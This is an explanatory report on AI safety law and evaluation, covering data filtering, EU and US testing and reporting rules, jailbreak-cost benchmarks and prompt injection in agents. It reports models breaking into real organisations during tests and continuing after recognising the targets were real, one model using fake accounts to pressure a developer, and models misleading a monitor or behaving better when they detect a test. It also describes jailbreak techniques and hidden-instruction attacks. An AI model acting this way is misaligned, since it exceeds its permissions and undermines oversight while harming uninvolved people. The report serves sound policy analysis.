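In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

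A filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so deploying it in an application that lets it search the web or a library of papers could supply what the maker had removed. The filtered models were small by current standards, and a larger model might work out some of the missing material from what remained.

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, at a much larger scale. Its engineers had noticed that Kimi got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training went on, although they had not set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that they traced this ability to security content in the general data for a later training phase and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. They removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

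Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the data. Each model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its own choosing. It had three attempts per task, and the targets included the Linux kernel with its usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results together with those of two other open models:

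| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The released model, K3.1 Pro, failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the 9.5 percent failed by the version that kept the data. But it still outscored its predecessor, K3, by 47.7 points. Without the cuts, the gain would have been 57.2 points, so the cuts reduced it by about a sixth.

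This may be partly because K3.1 Pro builds on K3. The engineers filtered the later training but could not remove what the base model had already learned. Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology, because a recipe for a pathogen depends on particular facts, while finding a flaw in a program uses the same skills as writing and debugging one. Removing everything useful for hacking would probably make the model much worse at programming.

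Moonshot's comparison does not test whether the effect lasts. To test that, someone would have to fine-tune the released model on hacking material and measure how quickly its score returned to 90 percent. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, which would let anyone with enough computing power run that test.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that it rests on an internal test. The argument also assumes that open and closed models are equally accessible to attackers. A closed model's maker can filter requests and suspend accounts, so an attacker may get less from a stronger closed model than from a weaker open one that no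 one monitors.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government agencies had the earlier K3 attack a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test.

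Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws require developers to filter dangerous material from their training data. The EU code lists filtering as one possible safeguard alongside refusals, output filters and staged access, and lets the developer choose. That flexibility makes sense for a model behind an API, where the other safeguards stay in place, but for an open model, filtering is the only one of the four that stays with the weights and is hard to undo.

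### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's one-third rule, a heavy modification makes a downstream developer a provider. The underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines use compute as an indicator:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

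Take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and a company that fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP:

- the line is 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- the fine-tune uses 10^22 ÷ 10^25 = 0.1 percent of the original compute
- the company could use about 333 times as much before it reached the line

For a model with 405 billion weights, reaching the compute threshold would take about 4 billion tokens of new text, according to the formula for estimating training compute. Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, so a company could remove every learned safeguard and stay far below the threshold.

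If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models, including cybersecurity.

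The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model's systemic risk in ways that the original maker could not reasonably foresee. This implies that the maker should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is consistent with the code's requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and says the rule is meant for the future.

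Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. A study by Davidson and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, examined techniques for improving finished models. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A developer could apply such a technique to a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The improved model could then match the benchmark score of one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer would have used at most 3 × 10^22 FLOP, while modifying that model brings new duties only at 10^24 FLOP. Gains on one benchmark do not always carry over to other tasks, but a model could become much more capable in this way without anyone taking on new duties.

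The Commission could in principle treat a modifier as a provider even below the compute threshold, because the guidelines call the threshold indicative and make a significant change in systemic risk the underlying test. A company that deliberately stripped the safeguards from a leading model would be an obvious case. But the Commission's FAQ states that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company accused of breaking the rules would surely cite it.

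### Options for regulating downstream developers

The one-third rule leaves nearly all downstream developers without duties for the models they modify, although some will have duties for the systems they build. Williams and colleagues compare three ways legislators could change this, which the table summarises.

| Approach | Possible duties | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Register and document modifications; test the result; avoid certain training data | Burdens small firms; hard to enforce; developers may lack the access or expertise to find risks |
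| Regulate the model's maker | Vet and monitor customers; restrict modifications; allow for them in safety tests | More surveillance of customers; more power for large makers; mostly impractical for open models |
| Rely on liability and voluntary guidance | Take reasonable care; follow good practice | Liability follows harm and is hard to prove; many developers may ignore guidance |

The main difficulty with the first approach is the number of developers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could examine all these developers, and most modifications are harmless.

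Duties on makers would apply to far fewer companies, many of which already monitor their customers and limit fine-tuning. But if a maker is held responsible for every misuse of a modified model, it may ban modification, and hospitals and small companies would lose useful specialised versions. A maker could also evade a rule that applied only to its main business by having a subsidiary fine-tune the model on prohibited data.

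Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and a requirement that makers consider how others might modify their models, while regulators investigate whether modified models are causing harm. If they are, duties should apply only to developers that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reason to believe the risk has become unacceptable. Those developers would have to register and show that they had not raised the risk too far or had brought it back down.

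This is a better trigger than compute because it would apply to a company that removed a model's refusals using ten examples. It is also harder to prove, since officials would need evidence of what the company knew. The developer of the hospital's assistant would probably not be covered if it had weakened the safeguards by accident, but it might be covered once its own tests revealed the problem.

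Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, although they think modified image generators have probably contributed to sexual deepfakes. Investigators rarely establish which model an offender used, let alone whether it had been modified, so the number of verified cases is a poor measure of how often modified models cause harm.

Someone who modifies a model to commit a crime is unlikely to register with a regulator. For open models, the companies that host the files may be easier for regulators to reach. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* argues that governance should extend to these hosts, as well as to the people who adapt models and build applications. A hosting company could remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. This would make existing copies harder to find, though it would not delete them.

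Hosting companies could also help deployers check what they are downloading. A maker can sign its files cryptographically, so that a deployer such as a hospital can confirm that nobody has changed the weights since. Batzolis and colleagues note that the field has no widely adopted standard for this and that many models circulate without any such check. A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the file is intact, but it does not show that the model is safe. Some models behave well at full precision but differently once compressed to run on cheaper hardware, so a hospital that compresses a signed model should test it again.

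## Dangerous capabilities and failing safeguards

A model can be dangerous even if nobody has stolen or altered its weights. Training can give it abilities that its maker never planned, and the safeguards against misusing them sometimes fail. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring makers to test their models and act on the results, so these rules can work only as well as the tests do.

### Abilities nobody specified

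In pre-training, a language model learns only to predict text, but that text includes program code, chemistry papers and sales pitches. A model that predicts such text well has picked up some programming, chemistry and persuasion without developers specifying those skills. Developers can forecast how far the average prediction error will fall as they add compute, but the average doesn't show when a particular skill will appear. Reinforcement learning can also produce unintended skills, such as the hacking skills that Moonshot's engineers noticed in Kimi.

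SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, as the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities.

A maker therefore has to find out what a model can do after training it. Tests can show more easily that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt or allowed too little time. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not carry out frontier research projects of several weeks fully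 and reliably on its own, but it based that judgement partly on information from Anthropic.

### Refusals and filters

A model's refusal behavior is learned in its weights, while filters are separate software around the model, often small trained models called classifiers. Some makers also run monitors that read the model's written reasoning before it answers.

These safeguards fail in different ways. A model learns to refuse from examples, so it may not refuse a harmful request that takes an unfamiliar form. Common jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, include role-playing, misdirection and encoding the request. A filter can catch a harmful answer even when the model has failed to refuse, and the maker can update it without retraining the model. But a company can overlook a gap in its filters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a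 security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that it had missed for eleven months and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result.

### Testing duties in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Makers must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice names four that every company signing its safety chapter has to assess:

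- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could make such an attack or accident easier to cause.
- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

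The company must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. It then follows these steps:

1. It writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and at which points it will test.
2. It collects evidence from evaluations, research and past incidents, works out how the model could cause harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.
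3. It compares the result with its own criteria, allowing a margin for error.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds it back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release.

The company sets its own criteria in the first step, although the AI Office can challenge them. The code is stricter about the quality of the tests, and requires testers to try as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. The company must usually also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

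Evaluators should also have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, since a filter would hide what the model can do. This is sensible, but it means the most dangerous version runs in test environments, several of which failed in 2026.

Chinese guidance sets a numerical pass mark for refusals. The 2024 technical document on which the national standard is based calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a service should refuse to answer, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of the ones testers ask. The questions mainly concern content that Chinese rules prohibit. Plain questions do not test resistance to jailbreaks, so a service that passes could still give way to a determined attacker.

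### Frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its safety framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. It does not include mass manipulation, the fourth risk in the EU code.

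When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. Neither law sets a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

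Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. They expect the evidence to help legislators write better rules later. That aim is reasonable when officials know less than companies, but it depends on companies reporting what goes wrong.

### Training, testing and internal use

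Most of the evidence about a model comes from the months before its release, and the laws differ in how much of that period they cover.

For a model meant for the EU market, the code requires a full assessment before release and lighter evaluations during development. The company decides in advance when to run the lighter evaluations, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more staff get access to the model.

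Models that a company uses only internally can fall outside the EU's rules, but California's law covers them. A large developer's framework must address the risk that such a model will bypass oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the office. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they match what the company publishes.

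Companies use unreleased models heavily. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks of AI agents working inside the companies. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

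### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, model testing caused harm when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to cheat on the evaluation they were taking.

OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

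- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so that it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
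- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had wrong information about their surroundings. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions until it became unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever interpretation let the task continue.

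Anthropic says that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the break-ins, which is a matter of how the company runs its tests. But the reckless behaviour came from training and could recur in any setting that isn't properly isolated. The EU code requires isolated environments, though mainly to stop a model from copying out its own weights, which none of Anthropic's models tried to do.

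The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem without any misconfiguration. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the model's cyber filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

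### What the companies had to report

The rules on reporting differ in speed, but the definition of a reportable incident turned out to matter more.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline after discovery | Does a break-in without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
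| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Generally no |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not |

California told reporters that the OpenAI break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law generally counts only events that cause actual harm. It makes an exception for models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

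In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53. It would have required reports when a model acted on its own in ways nobody had requested, if this made a very serious harm more likely. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now argues that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It has since asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

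Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code in 2025. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. If the incidents counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, the code's deadline for telling the AI Office was 29 July. It is less clear whether these rules cover the internal research model, because Anthropic had not put it on the market.

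All these deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they put no pressure on companies to look for one. Anthropic learned of the January incident only in August. The two organisations it managed to reach about the earlier break-ins had not noticed them either. Requiring companies to review test records regularly would therefore do more to uncover incidents than shortening the deadlines.

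The drawback of a broader definition is that officials would receive many minor reports and need enough staff to sort them. Ziosi and colleagues count this sorting among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks, and they want the state to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. A break-in at another company's live systems seems serious enough to report even if nobody is hurt, particularly since the next one could be at a hospital.

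### The price of a jailbreak

The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the filters that protect its public products, so the incidents don't show whether those filters would hold against a determined user. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the clearest comparison so far of how well such protections hold. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026.

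Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombined them into new jailbreaks. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker using their software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

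| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

The models with the strongest safeguards cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. Attackers can choose the least protected model, so the strong safeguards on Claude and GPT protect the public only from people who don't try other models, or from requests that the less protected models cannot carry out.

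The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a model without a known universal jailbreak may still have one. The attacks faced refusals, filters and monitors together, so the price doesn't show which of them stopped an attack.

Earlier results suggest that such weaknesses were widespread. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports tests of 39 text models, first with ordinary harmful requests and then with jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, 35 models received a lower safety grade, and the average score fell by 19.8 percentage points. Five models that also accept images lost 25.3 points on average.

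In September, Anthropic reported which of its newer safeguards would have stopped the break-ins. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor, which relied on the model's account, made the same mistake.

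FAR.AI argues that companies with weaker safeguards could adopt defences that other companies already use, since these cover every type of attack that worked. It has published a minimum standard based on those defences, which governments could require when they buy AI products. Existing laws are less specific. The EU code requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much defeating them should cost. Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, both signed the code's safety chapter in 2025. A year later, FAR.AI still defeated each company's safeguards for less than $300. The AI Office would have to decide whether safeguards that weak satisfy the code.

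### Whether tests can certify security

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues in *No Security Meter for AI* that no benchmark can certify that a model is secure. A published benchmark's questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have already seen the questions. Benchmarks also measure narrow tasks, while security depends on the whole system. The institute cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found they could exploit eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

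The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, Gary McGraw's group, compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when companies mostly looked for holes by attacking finished programs. Over the following decades, companies added reviews of code and design, and eventually began to assess how an organisation builds its software. The institute expects AI security to follow a similar course, and recommends cleaning up training data and adopting good assurance processes in the meantime.

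People who build evaluations accept much of this. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of an expert workshop that April, identifies three basic classes of weakness in security benchmarks for agents and concludes that the benchmarks are not yet secure. It proposes treating them with the same suspicion as any other security product and looking for ways to cheat them before trusting their scores. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want each evaluation to specify the attacker's goal and what the model is allowed to do.

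FAR.AI and MLCommons reply to McGraw that a test can be useful without certifying anything. FAR.AI presents its leaderboard as a minimum standard, so passing proves little, but failing shows that an attacker can break the model with known methods. MLCommons adds that a company can repeat the same test to see whether a new defence has worked. This reply is convincing for jailbreaks, where one success proves that the model can be broken, but weaker for a law that treats a passed test as permission to release a model.

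Anthropic's incidents show why. Suppose its testers had drawn 1,000 runs at random from the 141,006 it reviewed, six of which had gone wrong. The chance of finding at least one of the six would have been about 4 percent:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04

The kind of situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved seldom arose, but when Anthropic recreated it, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The company's earlier tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

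Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about 30 percent of the recreated runs. That could mean that training has improved, or that the newer models more often recognise a test and behave better because of it. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about which explanation is right. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good results depend partly on how realistic the test was, and more testing of the same kind would not solve that problem.

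### METR's check on Anthropic

An outside reviewer can examine a company's reasoning as well as its test scores. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February. The company reasoned that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knew about would cause little harm, and that severe unknown faults affecting all of a model's behaviour were very unlikely. It also expected its safeguards to limit most of the remaining harm.

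METR staff reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

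The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was complete or correct, because they worked only from the company's report. They called their review relatively lightweight. They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

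Their conclusion will also soon be out of date. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, a more capable model needs a new assessment even if its safeguards are unchanged.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second check in November, which covered the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. The greater access made METR's judgement better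 informed, but the redactions meant that readers had to take more of it on trust.

SB 53 would not have required either review. It requires large developers to disclose to what extent they use outside evaluators, but they can comply by stating that they used none.

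## Prompt injection and the permissions given to AI agents

In prompt injection, someone other than the user places an instruction in text that the model will read, such as an email, a document or a web page. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the model's safeguards. A prompt injection attacker only needs a way to get the text in front of the model, not access to the model or the user's account.

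### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the software has retrieved. Markers show where each part begins, and makers train their models to give the developer and the user priority over text from elsewhere. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned this priority from examples, so it usually holds but can fail.

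Programmers solved a similar problem in databases, where an attacker could type a command into a form field and a badly written program would run it. They set the structure of the database command before adding the user's text, so that the database could only treat the text as data. A language model has no such step, because it interprets instructions and data by the same process.

The boundary would also be hard to define. A clinician may use a referral letter to ask the hospital to repeat a blood test in six weeks, and a useful assistant should put that in the note. The clinician is entitled to ask for the test but not for another patient's file, and the wording of the two requests may not show that difference.

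Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that injected text can also reach a model through a tool's output or an agent's stored memory, where it may persist after the original conversation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and an agent's memory, and the underlying flaw was the same each time.

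### One sentence, two hospital assistants

Suppose the hospital's note-taking assistant comes in two versions that use the same model. One reads incoming letters and drafts notes, and the other can also send records to other clinics. A referral letter arrives containing an instruction, invisible to staff, to send the patient's full record to an outside address. In both versions the model tries to follow the instruction.

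The drafting version cannot send anything, though it may write in the note that it has sent the record. A clinician would probably find that odd and delete it. An injected instruction to leave out an allergy, for example, could do more harm, because readers notice a strange addition more easily than an omission. So someone needs to check the notes against the source even when the assistant has no tools.

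The version of the assistant that can send messages passes the record to a stranger within seconds, and nobody can get it back. The draft note may look normal. The disclosure is a personal data breach, which the GDPR generally requires the hospital to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the assistant can open every patient's file, a similar injected sentence could expose thousands of files.

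Between these two extremes, the developer and the hospital can let the assistant send records only to clinics on an approved list, or open only the file of the patient in the consultation. If ordinary software enforces these limits, no wording in the letter can change them.

### Attacks on live products

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity, an agent for programmers, to steal a user's credentials and code and send them out. The paper takes the case from PromptArmor, a security firm, and does not give the number of people affected.

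*New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, August 2026) reported that a researcher at the security company Adversa had made Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. The researcher had warned of the problem in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the report came out. A similar attack had obtained a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot that week.

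*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools aimed specifically at AI agents.

### How much training helps

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week public competition. The 464 participants tried to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read during a routine task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails marked one about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

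Participants in a prompt injection competition made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several model makers sponsored the competition, though participants did not know which model they were attacking.

A 17-fold difference between models matters in practice. Suppose 20 malicious letters reach the hospital in a year, and each has the same independent chance of success as an attempt in the competition:

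- at 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10 percent
- at 8.5 percent, it is 1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83 percent

Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt than the participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the measured success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

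More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attacks. The correlation between scores on a science test and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable the models are.

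Newer models resist prompt injection better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder reports that on another test by the same organisers, Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, no successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

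Training also seems to work better against attacks from users than against instructions planted in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, in which the instruction is in material that a tool supplies. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the odds of a breach in a real product. OpenAI has conceded that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder.

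### How much controls outside the model help

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and reported by VentureBeat, show that the success of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without those safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. With the safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was still 57.1 percent.

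The model was the same in both settings, so someone who read only the coding result would badly misjudge an agent that clicks through web pages. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of permissions. The safeguards Anthropic added prevented only about a quarter of the breaches that a persistent attacker would otherwise have achieved.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested a stricter design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a fixed plan. Another reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before a tool uses it. The system completed 77 percent of a standard set of agent tasks with a provable guarantee of security, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. The guarantee covers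 the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads, so a false statement in a letter could still end up in a patient's notes.

A loss of seven percentage points is worth accepting for an assistant that can send medical records, but it may be too large for one that only sorts newsletters. The right balance depends on the task, which the model's maker usually does not know.

### Article 15 and its list of attacks

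Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists the attacks that a provider's technical measures must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- attacks on confidentiality
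- flaws in the model

The list does not name prompt injection. A hidden instruction could count as an input designed to cause a mistake, but that phrase comes from research on images altered to fool a classifier. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction has read it correctly, and each step it takes may look reasonable. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the list concentrates on tampering at particular points, whereas an agent can cause harm by combining several actions that are harmless on their own.

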